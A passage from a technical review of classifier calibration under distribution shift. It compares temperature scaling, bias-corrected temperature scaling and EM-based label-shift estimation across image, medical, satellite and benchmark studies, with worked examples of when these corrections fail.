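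The corrections differ much less in accuracy than in weight error. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1, BCTS reduced EM's squared error by a factor of about 36 but added less than half a point of accuracy. Most images have one class with a very high probability, so a moderate error in the weights does not change their predicted class.

The biases can also raise accuracy even without EM, because they can change the predicted class. This probably explains most of the difference between TS and BCTS on CIFAR-10 with α = 10, where the weight errors were nearly equal but BCTS raised accuracy by 0.6 points more. On retinopathy with 50% healthy images, the weight errors were again similar, but accuracy rose by 4.6 points with BCTS and 2.7 with TS.

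Across the datasets, a correction's NLL on unshifted data predicted the benefit of adaptation better than its expected calibration error (ECE) did. This is useful because a user can compute the NLL before any shift occurs.

The CIFAR-100 gains are puzzling because they hardly depend on the size of the shift. As the shift got milder, the gain with BCTS fell from 5.8 points to 0.8 on CIFAR-10, but only from 24.3 to 21.1 on CIFAR-100. With α = 10, a CIFAR-100 class typically becomes about 30% more or less common. If one class has a weight of 0.7 and another a weight of 1.3, adaptation switches a prediction from the first to the second only if the second already had more than 54% of the first's probability. Such a switch raises the chance of being right by at most 30 points, a maximum reached only when the two classes were exactly tied. A gain of 21 points would require such near-ties on most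 of the images.

Another experiment also suggests that label shift cannot account for these gains. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021) trained a network on equally common CIFAR-100 classes and tested it on a target where the most common class had over 100 times as many images as the rarest, a much stronger shift than α = 10. Adapting the network with BCTS and the true target class frequencies raised its accuracy by only 6.8 points, from 63.8% to 70.7% after rounding.

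The bias terms cannot explain the CIFAR-100 gains either, because TS has none and gained almost as much. Possible causes include an unrecognised difference between the calibration and test images and a problem with the baseline. The baseline accuracies might help identify the cause, but the accuracy tables list only changes. The CIFAR-100 gains are therefore weak evidence that adapting to label shift helps.

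### An independent test

Garg and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and added their mixture of two normal distributions. They varied the strength of the shift and the number of target examples, and drew 100 datasets for each setting. They used BCTS for the image datasets and exact probabilities for the mixture, so calibration error doesn't affect EM's results on the mixture.

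EM had a lower squared error than BBSE and RLLS in every setting, by a factor of 2 to 10, and its advantage was greatest under strong shift, as in the original experiments. This supports the original results for EM with BCTS on datasets with ten equally common source classes. It does not cover CIFAR-100 or retinopathy, where the original results were less consistent, or compare BCTS with TS or VS.

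### Newer estimators

Zhang and colleagues' incremental method starts with the most confident predictions and updates the class frequencies one prediction at a time. They compared it with EM and RLLS on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using one network per dataset and 50 random target sets for each value of α. The table gives the mean squared error of the weights on CIFAR-10, multiplied by 1,000, with 2,500 calibration images:

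| Correction | EM, α = 0.1 | Incremental, α = 0.1 | RLLS, α = 0.1 | EM, α = 10 | Incremental, α = 10 | RLLS, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 12.6 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| TS | 9.5 | 7.6 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| No-bias vector scaling | 3.6 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| BCTS | 3.2 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| VS | 0.9 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

The incremental method beat EM in every row, and with BCTS it reduced the error by about a third at α = 0.1 and by 70% at α = 10. Under strong shift, the choice of correction mattered more than the choice of estimator. EM with VS had less than half the error of the incremental method with BCTS. EM also beat the incremental method in some other comparisons, such as on MNIST with TS, where it was slightly better in all nine settings.

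These results confirm that EM needs a good correction to beat RLLS under strong shift. The errors are not directly comparable with those of Alexandari and colleagues, who used different networks and reported medians. A mean can be much higher than a median if EM fails badly on a few target sets.

Zhang and colleagues also found that EM had a lower error with TS than with BCTS in all nine CIFAR-10 settings when they divided the estimated target frequencies by label counts instead of average predictions. With α = 10 and 1,000 calibration images, the error was 0.0006 with TS and 0.0039 with BCTS. With 4,000 images, the BCTS error fell to 0.0008, roughly as expected if it came mainly from chance variation in the fitted biases. A single temperature is less subject to such variation. Class-specific corrections still helped under strong shift, where EM with VS had an error of 0.0009 with 2,500 images,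 compared with 0.0025 for TS.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, adaptation did not significantly change accuracy under the milder shifts. This finding is closer to the earlier results for CIFAR-10 than to those for CIFAR-100.

Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization*, try to improve calibration during training instead of afterwards. They train the network to minimise

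$$\text{NLL} + \zeta \sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

where the second term, averaged over the training examples, penalises confident predictions and $\zeta$ sets its strength. They then estimate the weights by maximum likelihood as usual. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this gave a lower weight error than the standard maximum-likelihood method across 20 values of α between 0.1 and 10, with 100 trials for each.

The method requires retraining, so it cannot replace BCTS for a trained network. The penalty also pushes every prediction towards lower confidence, which would not help an underconfident network. Wu and colleagues do not mention BCTS when describing their baselines, so the results do not show that the penalty is better than post-hoc correction.

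They also used the estimated weights to train a shared CIFAR-10 classifier on data held at five sites with different class frequencies. Its average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 57.9% with the true weights, so estimation errors lowered accuracy only slightly. The gap was larger on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, where accuracy was 75.2% with the estimated weights and 82.7% with the true ones.

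All these methods estimate one set of frequencies for a fixed batch of target data. In a clinic, the frequencies may keep changing. Ruihan Wu and colleagues extended BBSE to this situation in 2021. Zhang and colleagues leave extending their method to continuous streams of data for future work.

### Networks trained on uneven classes

The CIFAR and MNIST experiments above start from equally common classes. Real training data often have a few common classes and many rare ones, which researchers call a long-tailed distribution. Sipka and colleagues trained networks on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 classes, and tested them on equally common classes. They also tested the opposite direction on CIFAR-100 and Places365. The table gives the accuracy in percent:

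| Training and target classes | No adaptation | EM, no correction | EM, BCTS | True frequencies, BCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, equal to long-tailed | 63.8 | 67.2 | 69.2 | 70.7 |
| Places365, equal to long-tailed | 58.2 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed to equal | 31.7 | 32.8 | 29.4 | 34.4 |
| Places365, long-tailed to equal | 25.1 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 33.4 |
| ImageNet, long-tailed to equal | 34.3 | 34.6 | 27.3 | 37.4 |

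BCTS helped or made no difference when the training classes were equally common. When the networks were trained on long-tailed data, it lowered EM's accuracy by 3.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.4 points on ImageNet, leaving it below the accuracy without adaptation. Sipka and colleagues suggest that the class-specific parameters overfit the calibration set, and conclude that BCTS is unreliable for such networks.

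The harm seems to arise when EM estimates the target frequencies, since BCTS did not lower accuracy on any of these datasets when the true frequencies were used. Penalising the biases, as structured vector scaling does, might make the estimates more stable, but Sipka and colleagues tested only plain BCTS.

They propose an estimator that uses the confusion matrix without inverting it. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of the inputs in each of two classes correctly, but predicts class A for every target input. Inverting the matrix gives frequencies of 4/3 for A and −1/3 for B. Their method instead finds the most likely frequencies that are at least zero and sum to 1, which here are 1 and 0. If $n_i$ target inputs have the predicted label $i$, and $C_{ik}$ is the share of class $k$ inputs with that label, the method maximises

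$$\sum_i n_i \ln \sum_k C_{ik}\,\pi'_k$$

This is equivalent to MLLS-CM, which Garg and colleagues studied and which combines maximum likelihood with the confusion matrix. A version that uses average probabilities instead of predicted labels was more robust than EM after long-tailed training. On ImageNet, it reached 35.9% with or without BCTS. EM did slightly better with few target images, and on Places365 when the shift went from equal to long-tailed classes.

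Sipka and colleagues also compared adaptation with retraining. They retrained each network with its training examples resampled to match the known target frequencies. For the shift from long-tailed to equal classes on ImageNet, retraining gave an accuracy of 30.0%, while adapting the original network gave 37.3% even without calibration. They ran each retraining experiment only once, but adaptation was more accurate on all three datasets.

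A prior on the target frequencies can also make EM more stable. Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues, in *Label Shift Estimation for Class-Imbalance Problem*, mix EM's estimate with equal frequencies at every step:

$$\pi'_k \leftarrow \lambda\,\bar{p}'_k + \frac{1-\lambda}{K}$$

Here $\bar{p}'_k$ is the average adapted probability of class $k$. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and 1,000 classes, no class's estimated frequency can fall below 0.01%, a tenth of an equal share. The method chooses $\lambda$ from the data and relies more on equal frequencies if the ordinary EM estimate is already close to them or if the source classes are very uneven.

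The next table gives the accuracy of a network trained on long-tailed ImageNet. Both versions of EM use label counts for the source class frequencies. In the two uneven targets, the most common class appears 25 times as often as the rarest.

| Target classes | No adaptation | EM | BBSE with probabilities | EM with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same classes common as in training | 62.6 | 59.1 | 61.0 | 60.7 |
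| All equally common | 45.3 | 46.5 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Order reversed | 26.6 | 38.3 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

The prior helped in all three cases, but not adapting at all was still better when the target resembled the training data. Ye and colleagues ran many such tests on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Places. Their method had the lowest weight error in 50% to 55% of the CIFAR-100 settings and in 68% to 92% of the ImageNet and Places settings. The prior favours equal class frequencies, which suits some of these targets. For the long-tailed ImageNet network and 25,000 target images, the prior reduced EM's error from 26.0 to 3.9 when the target classes were nearly equal (α = 10), but only from 36.2 to 20.7 when they were less equal (α = 1).

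Ye and colleagues do not mention BCTS in their main description of these experiments, so the comparison provides little evidence about EM with BCTS. But both studies show that results obtained with equally common source classes do not hold when the source classes are long-tailed.

### Medical images

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, studied 30 medical imaging tasks, including X-ray, microscopy and endoscopy. The tasks had between two and eight classes, and 24 had only two. They created target sets by subsampling held-out images so that the most common class was up to ten times as common as the rarest.

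They did not estimate the new frequencies from the images. Instead, they assumed that a clinic could obtain them from medical records or epidemiological research. They used the BCTS formula, which they call "affine scaling", but multiplied each calibration example's loss by the importance weight of its class. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each bias gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_{y_i}\,q_{ik} = \pi'_k,$$

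where $q_{ik}$ is the corrected probability of class $k$ for example $i$. The average probabilities on the reweighted calibration set thus match the new frequencies $\pi'_k$.

Suppose half of the calibration images show a malignant tumour, but the clinic sees ten benign cases for every malignant one. The loss weights are then 1.82 for benign cases and 0.18 for malignant ones. If BCTS has the right form for the network, weighting the loss has the same effect as fitting ordinary BCTS and then applying the Bayes correction, which here lowers the malignant logit by ln 10, or 2.30, relative to the benign one. Otherwise, weighting gives the temperature and biases that work best for the new mix of patients.

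Without correction, the classwise calibration error grew with the shift. TS did not solve the problem, with or without a weighted loss. Only BCTS with weights kept the error close to zero throughout. On the two-class tasks, it made an average of 25% fewer wrong decisions than the original networks. This figure includes the benefits of both correcting the networks' original miscalibration and adapting to the new class frequencies.

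A clinic would know the prevalences only approximately, so Godau and colleagues repeated the experiments with random errors added to these estimates and got similar results. They also found that decision thresholds tuned on balanced development data did not carry over to the new prevalences.

The accuracy measured during development may not carry over either. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of malignant cases and correctly clears 90% of benign ones. Its accuracy is 85% on a balanced test set but 89% at the clinic with ten benign cases for every malignant one. Godau and colleagues recommend calculating the expected cost of mistakes with the new frequencies:

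$$\text{EC} = \sum_k \pi'_k \sum_j c_{kj}\,R_{kj}$$

Here $R_{kj}$ is the share of class $k$ inputs that the classifier assigns to class $j$, and $c_{kj}$ is the cost of that decision. If every mistake has a cost of 1, the expected cost is 1 minus the accuracy. In the paper's experiments, this method gave reliable estimates of performance on the target sets without target labels.

Such corrections were rare in practice. Only one of 53 publications from 2020 to early 2023 that used the same datasets explicitly mentioned recalibration. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment*, a 2025 journal article, still states that the effect of prevalence shifts on deployed algorithms is often overlooked.

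### Real changes in class frequencies

Label shift holds by design in the simulated tests, because the researchers draw the target images of each class from the same pool as the source images and change only the class frequencies. This is also true of the medical study, although its images come from real patients. In a real outbreak, the images within each class might change too, so label shift might not hold.

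Of these studies, only the one by Sipka and colleagues includes targets whose class frequencies the researchers did not set. In one test, they trained a network on WebVision, a large collection of web images with uneven classes and unreliable labels, and applied it to ImageNet, where the classes are equally common. Using BCTS and the known target frequencies raised accuracy from 57.1% to 58.2%. The two collections may also differ in the kinds of images they contain, so this is not necessarily a pure label shift.

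The other test used a classifier for 10,000 plant species and a later test set of 2,072 images. Applying EM after calibration raised accuracy from 38.0% to 41.4%, or about 70 more images classified correctly. Most of the species did not appear in the test set, so much of the benefit may have come from lowering the probabilities of absent species.

Both results are encouraging, but neither test compared BCTS with TS, and only the plant test required estimating the new frequencies. Neither test examined how a disease's prevalence changes over time or differs between hospitals. Godau and colleagues consider it essential to validate an adapted classifier on real data from the new environment.

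## What happens when the inputs change as well?

Temperature scaling (TS) and bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) can leave large calibration errors when the inputs change, and sometimes they make the errors worse. Both methods fit their parameters to the relation between logits and outcomes in the source data. If a new scanner or a different group of patients changes that relation, the temperature and biases do not adjust. Adapting to new class frequencies does not solve this either, because it assumes that the inputs typical of each class have not changed.

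### Why a fitted correction stops working

Calibration can fail even under pure covariate shift, where the probability of each class given the input stays the same. Suppose the clinic's network gives younger and older patients with certain symptoms the same logits, and the corrected probability of influenza is 0.7, but 80% of the younger patients and 50% of the older ones have influenza. The probability is right in the source, where two thirds of these patients are younger. If the clinic begins to serve a retirement home and two thirds of these patients are now older, only 60% have influenza. TS and BCTS use only the logits, so they cannot treat the two groups differently.

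Noisier inputs cause another kind of failure. Take a two-class problem with equally common classes, in which the difference $d$ between the logits is normally distributed with mean $m$ in class A, mean $-m$ in class B and variance $s^2$ in both. The true log-odds of A are then $\kappa d$, with slope

$$\kappa = \frac{2m}{s^2}$$

After calibration on the source, $\kappa$ is 1. If noise raises the variance by half and leaves the means unchanged, $\kappa$ falls to 0.67. Predictions with a confidence of 0.90 are then right only 81% of the time. Dividing the logits by a new temperature of $1/\kappa$, here 1.5, would restore calibration exactly.

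Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derives this slope for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as the users of a website, partly from the features of their neighbours. The slope depends on the homophily $h$, the share of links that join two nodes of the same class. With two classes,

$$\kappa = \frac{(2h_t-1)\,\bigl(1+4h_s(1-h_s)\rho\bigr)}{(2h_s-1)\,\bigl(1+4h_t(1-h_t)\rho\bigr)},$$

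where $h_s$ and $h_t$ are the homophily in the source and target, and $\rho$ measures how clearly the features separate the classes. With $\rho = 1$ and a source homophily of 0.8, the formula gives:

| Target homophily | Slope κ | Best temperature | Accuracy at confidence 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 97% |
| 0.8 (no shift) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 1.68 | 79% |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 3.59 | 65% |

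A shift can therefore cause underconfidence as well as overconfidence. Extra noise in the features, by contrast, can only lower the slope.

On simulated graphs, the predicted temperatures had a correlation of 0.99 with the best temperatures, which Bahi found by using target labels. The average difference was 0.11. The simulated data follow the assumptions of the theory, so this agreement mainly confirms the derivation. Real graphs provide a harder test. The next table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on five of them after the addition of noise to the target features:

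| Graph | Classes | No correction | Source temperature | Best target temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 18 | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.022 |
| amazon-ratings | 5 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| tolokers | 2 | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| minesweeper | 2 | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.020 |
| questions | 2 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

The source temperature lowered the ECE on four of the five graphs, although Bahi describes source-fitted corrections as failing under shift. On three of those four, the ECE was still at least three times as high as with the best target temperature. That temperature, a single number, removed most of the top-label error on every graph, but finding it required target labels.

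### Corrupted images and advertising data

The standard evidence on this problem comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), who fitted TS and several other methods on clean data and tested them on increasingly distorted data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and compression, each at five intensities. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements from the company Criteo, and simulated change by replacing some categorical inputs with random values.

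The table gives the median ECE over the altered versions of each dataset. The ensemble averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. Dropout averages many predictions from one network, switching off a random part of it each time.

| Data | No correction | TS | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
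| Criteo | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

TS still helped on corrupted images, though less than dropout or the ensemble, and its error grew quickly as the corruption became more severe. On the worst quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 versions, the ECE after TS was at least 0.180, compared with 0.110 for the ensemble. On the Criteo data, TS made calibration worse, and the median negative log-likelihood (NLL) rose from 0.788 to 0.829.

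Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on clean data usually does not translate into better calibration under shift. The slope $\kappa$ helps explain why TS can help in one case and harm in another. If a network is overconfident in the source and even more overconfident in the target, the source temperature is above 1 and corrects part of the error. If the network is underconfident in the source, the fitted temperature is below 1 and raises every confidence, which worsens calibration if the shift makes the network overconfident. This risk applies to the recent image models that Hekler and colleagues found to be underconfident on clean photographs.

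Results from newer architectures weakened the 2019 conclusion. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, evaluated 180 image models from 16 families, fitting temperatures on a fifth of the clean ImageNet validation images. Both before and after TS, calibration worsened more slowly with increasing corruption for Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which do not use convolutions, than for the other families. Larger models were slightly less well calibrated than smaller ones on clean images but better calibrated under shift.

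Minderer and colleagues also found that the architectures best calibrated on clean images remained the best calibrated on a range of shifted test sets. The earlier study mostly compared different ways of improving the same network, so the two findings are compatible. A good result on clean images may therefore be a reason to choose one architecture over another, but a low clean ECE after TS is weak evidence of how the correction will perform on changed inputs.

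### Satellite images under cloud

The link between clean and shifted calibration did not hold in a later test on satellite and aerial images. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues compared 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026). Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, and one used random features. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a linear classifier on the features for each of four datasets with 10 to 45 classes. They fitted the temperature on 400 clean images per dataset, then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity.

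At the middle level of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and nearly all of the models became overconfident. TS raised the average ECE slightly, from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite-pretrained encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs. Both groups had an average ECE below 0.04 on clean images, so there was little miscalibration to correct in the source, and a temperature close to 1 has almost no effect in the target either.

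The encoders' ranking by clean ECE was almost unrelated to their ranking under this level of cloud (rank correlation 0.07). Chance may explain part of this, because the clean ECEs all lay between 0.020 and 0.064 and three of the four test sets had only about 1,000 images. The large differences under cloud are more reliable, with ECE ranging from 0.09 for Swin-Tiny, an encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs, to 0.65 for the random features.

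The averages also hide large differences in the effect of TS. The next table shows the change in ECE and NLL for five encoders, where negative values are improvements:

| Encoder | ECE, middle level | NLL, middle level | ECE, heaviest cloud | NLL, heaviest cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi-v2-300 | −0.066 | −3.282 | −0.057 | −4.936 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.025 | −0.170 | −0.026 | −0.305 |
| ViT-L/16 | +0.007 | −0.049 | +0.011 | −0.104 |
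| Panopticon | +0.027 | +0.449 | +0.039 | +0.895 |
| Swin-Tiny | +0.069 | +0.112 | +0.083 | +0.517 |

For ViT-L/16, TS made the ECE worse but the NLL better. The same happened on average across all 16 encoders under the heaviest cloud, where TS raised the ECE by 0.010 and lowered the NLL by 0.31. But nearly all of that drop in NLL comes from Prithvi-v2-300. Without that encoder, the NLL fell by an average of only 0.006.

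NLL and ECE can disagree because NLL has no upper limit. Suppose a network is wrong and the logit of its predicted class is 20 higher than that of the true class. A temperature of 2 lowers the NLL penalty from about 20 to 10, but the confidence stays above 0.999, so the ECE barely changes. One dataset with many such errors can dominate the average NLL across datasets, even if TS worsens calibration on the others. Since TS leaves the refinement error unchanged, a lower expected NLL means the whole probability vector is better calibrated, as measured by NLL. A clinic that accepts diagnoses above a confidence threshold would still need to check the ECE or the error rate above that threshold.

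Averaging five separately trained linear classifiers reduced the ECE under moderate cloud, but the ECE remained large. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a probabilistic model, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

### Do the class biases help or harm?

None of these experiments separates the effect of the class biases from that of the temperature. Ovadia, Minderer, Lehmann and their colleagues tested TS, and Bahi's theory assumes equally common classes and no biases. Their results show what can go wrong with a temperature fitted on source data, which BCTS also uses. They don't show whether BCTS is more or less robust than TS.

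A simple calculation shows that the biases could have either effect. In the earlier example of normally distributed logits, the exact correction of the difference $d$ was $0.5d - 0.5$, which is BCTS with a temperature of 2 and a bias of −0.5 for A. Now suppose a new scanner changes every $d$ by the same amount:

| Change in $d$ | Exact correction in the target | Error of source BCTS | Error with the bias removed |
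|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | $0.5d$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| None | $0.5d - 0.5$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| +1 | $0.5d - 1$ | 0.5 | 1 |

The errors are in log-odds. The slope stays the same in all three cases, so changing the temperature alone could not repair the second correction after a change of +1. The source bias does harm if the scanner lowers $d$, and is too small but better than none if the scanner raises it. A user would need labelled target data to find out which case applies.

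### When annotators disagree

The meaning of the labels can also differ between calibration and use. Annotators often disagree about how to label a photograph or a sentence, but a typical dataset records only the majority answer. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measured how well the probabilities from TS match the full spread of answers in two datasets. One has about 51 answers for each CIFAR-10 test image. The other, ChaosNLI, has 100 answers for each pair of sentences, where annotators judged whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

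Dogah fitted one temperature on single labels and another on the spread of annotators' answers for half of the test examples, then compared the two on the other half. The comparison used the Brier score, computed against the share of annotators who chose each class rather than a single true class. The single-label temperature did worse in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.002 to 0.003 for images and 0.045 to 0.134 for sentences. The temperature fitted to the annotators' answers was 1.26 to 3.48 times as high, so matching the annotators required less confident predictions.

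Single labels do not have to cause this problem. If each label is the answer of one randomly chosen annotator, the expected NLL for an example is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln p_y\bigr] = -\sum_k q_k \ln p_k,$$

where $q_k$ is the share of annotators who choose class $k$. Fitting to many such labels therefore leads to the same temperature as fitting to the full spread. Majority labels are different. If 60% of annotators choose the same answer for every example in a group, the majority label is always that answer, and the fitted confidence moves towards 1 instead of 0.6.

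The large gaps for sentences probably have a second cause. ChaosNLI consists of unusually ambiguous pairs, so the examples changed along with the labels. On one part of ChaosNLI, DistilBERT, a small language model, had an ECE of 0.241 against majority answers when the temperature was fitted to ordinary labels, and 0.041 when it was fitted to the spread of annotators' answers. If the labels had been the only change, the first temperature should have done better on majority answers. The calibration and test images are more alike, so the image results give a cleaner estimate of the effect of annotator disagreement, which was small for images.

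### When class frequencies and inputs both change

A real outbreak may combine label shift with other changes. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) point out that during the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of positive cases changed together with treatment, the ages of infected people and the virus itself. They use the term "relaxed label shift" for cases where the class frequencies change freely and the inputs within each class change only to a limited extent.

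The benchmark has 14 datasets of images, text and tabular data. The input changes come from existing collections, such as images from other hospitals or later years. Resampling the target data to change the class frequencies then gave 560 pairs of source and target. Most of the experiments used RLLS, the regularised method based on the confusion matrix, to estimate the new frequencies, and then applied the Bayes correction to the classifier's probabilities. The results therefore test the adaptation step that usually follows BCTS, but not BCTS itself.

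The table gives the accuracy in percent of classifiers trained only on source data, averaged over all of the targets and strengths of label shift for each dataset:

| Dataset | Change in the inputs | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retiring Adults | Census data from a later year | 77.4 | 80.0 |
| Civilcomments | Comments on other online articles | 86.8 | 89.1 |
| FMoW | Satellite images from later years | 69.0 | 70.3 |
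| Camelyon | Tissue images from other hospitals | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| Visda | Computer-generated to real images | 53.4 | 52.1 |
| OfficeHome | Product photographs to art, clip art and other photographs | 59.4 | 57.9 |
| DomainNet | Photographs to paintings, sketches and clip art | 50.5 | 48.2 |

Adaptation raised accuracy on 11 of the 14 datasets. The three exceptions are Visda, OfficeHome and DomainNet, where the appearance of each class changes most obviously. Average accuracy across the 11 image datasets rose only from 68.9% to 69.0%, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. Label-shift methods can still help when their main assumption is modestly violated, but a change in image style can make them harmful.

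The benefit also depended on the size of the label shift. For most of the training methods, Garg and colleagues found a significant gain when the label frequencies changed strongly and no significant effect when they changed little or not at all. They also compared RLLS and maximum-likelihood label shift (MLLS) with averaging the classifier's predictions, and found that the strength of the shift determined which approach estimated the frequencies more accurately. They leave it to future research to explain mathematically how such estimators behave when their assumptions are violated.

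### What does EM return?

Expectation maximisation (EM), the usual algorithm for MLLS, can adjust only the class frequencies, so it treats any change in the classifier's outputs as a change in those frequencies. With unlimited data and a calibrated classifier, it returns the frequencies whose implied distribution of outputs is closest to the actual one in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If label shift holds, the two distributions match. If it doesn't, EM still converges and returns frequencies that sum to 1.

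The earlier example with two normal distributions shows how large the error can be. Classes A and B are equally common, and the input has a mean of 1 in A and −1 in B, with variance 1. The classifier predicts A if the input is at least zero and B otherwise, with a calibrated confidence of 0.84 either way. Suppose a new scanner adds 0.5 to every input while the class frequencies stay the same. The classifier now labels 62% of the inputs as A, and EM estimates that 68% are A, although the true share is still 50%.

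Adapting the probabilities then makes them worse. Of the inputs that the classifier labels A, 75% belong to A. The original probability of 0.84 was already too high, and the Bayes correction raises it to 0.92. More target data would not help, nor would better calibration on the source, where the classifier was already perfectly calibrated. A finer classifier that outputs the exact source probability for every input would lead to a similar error, with an estimated share of about 70%.

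### Which checks can reveal the problem?

The tests for label shift described earlier cannot identify the cause of a change. In the scanner example, both Saerens and colleagues' likelihood ratio test and Lipton and colleagues' comparison of predicted labels would detect a change given a large enough sample. A user who assumes label shift would take the result as confirmation that A has become more common.

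A more useful check is to reweight the source calibration examples by the importance weights from EM and compare the distribution of their predicted probabilities with that of the target inputs. In the scanner example with exact source probabilities, the fitted frequencies imply that 12% of target inputs should have a predicted probability for A above 0.98, but 17% do. With 1,000 target inputs, this gap is more than four standard errors, which is strong evidence against label shift. With 100, it is only about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance.

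This check needs a classifier with many distinct outputs. The version that outputs only two vectors would pass it, because a class share of 68% exactly reproduces the 62% of inputs labelled A.

Confidence alone does not reliably flag wrong predictions when the inputs change. Lehmann and colleagues tested whether accuracy rises when a model discards the least confident 10% of its predictions. The gain fell to about zero as the corruption became severe, because many wrong predictions had high confidence. They suggest using the network's internal features instead, which still carried information about the shift. But a small change in the features does not mean the predictions are reliable. The features of satellite-pretrained encoders changed less under corruption than those of encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs, yet their predictions became more overconfident.

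Some changes cannot be detected from unlabelled data. Suppose half of the clinic's patients have a cold and half have influenza. A new strain then gives 40% of the influenza patients exactly the symptoms of a cold. Now 70% of all patients have cold symptoms, as they would if colds had risen from 50% to 70% of cases. EM therefore estimates that 70% of patients have colds, and every comparison of outputs, features or even complete patient records is consistent with label shift. Only confirmed diagnoses from new patients could show that the share of colds is still 50%.

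## Can a model be recalibrated without labels from the new data?

A model can be recalibrated without target labels, but only by assuming that the source and target have something specific in common. If the assumption is wrong, the new probabilities can be worse than the old ones. A rough calculation suggests that about 100 labelled target examples are often enough to refit a temperature, but not to refit a bias for each of many classes.

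### Why some assumption is necessary

Take the A/B classifier after bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS), which gives A a probability of 0.7 on half of the source inputs and 0.1 on the other half. Suppose that the input is a single test result, positive in the first half and negative in the second. In the target, 75% of the results are positive, and nobody knows the labels. Covariate shift and label shift can both explain this:

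| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Share of A in the target | 55% | 80% |
| True probability of A after a positive result | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| True probability of A after a negative result | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Both columns have the same source data and unlabelled target inputs, so a method that uses only these data must give the same output for both. The probability it gives after a negative result will therefore be off by at least 0.15 in one of them, even with more unlabelled data.

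Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a similar result for prediction sets, which list every plausible class for an input. They construct two targets with the same inputs but different labels. Any method that uses no target labels and reliably covers every class in both targets must return unnecessarily large sets in one of them. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) gives an extreme example in which the inputs carry no information about the class, so the class frequencies can change without affecting the inputs.

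These results do not rule out recalibration under covariate shift or label shift, because each assumption excludes one column of the table. Existing methods rely on different assumptions:

| Approach | Data from the target | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Weight source examples by input | Unlabelled inputs | Each input has the same class probabilities as before |
| Weight source examples by class | Unlabelled inputs | Each class has the same typical inputs as before |
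| Fit on perturbed or varied source data | None | The variations resemble the real change |
| Fit on guessed labels | Unlabelled inputs | Errors on artificial examples resemble real errors |
| Vary the temperature with the input | Only the input to classify | Unfamiliar inputs need the same kind of correction as in the source |

### Weighting source examples by input

Under covariate shift, a labelled source example is still valid in the target, but it may be too common or too rare. The remedy is to weight each example by $w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)$, which measures how much more common its input is in the target. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, estimate this weight by training a second classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If $g(x)$ is its probability that an input comes from the source,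 and both samples are equally large, then

$$w(x) = \frac{1-g(x)}{g(x)}$$

They then choose the temperature that minimises the weighted Brier score on the source calibration set.

In the earlier retirement home example, the share of younger patients falls from two thirds to one third, so the weights are 0.5 for younger patients and 2 for older ones. Influenza rates are 80% among younger patients and 50% among older ones, so the weighted share with influenza is 2/3 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is the correct share for the target population.

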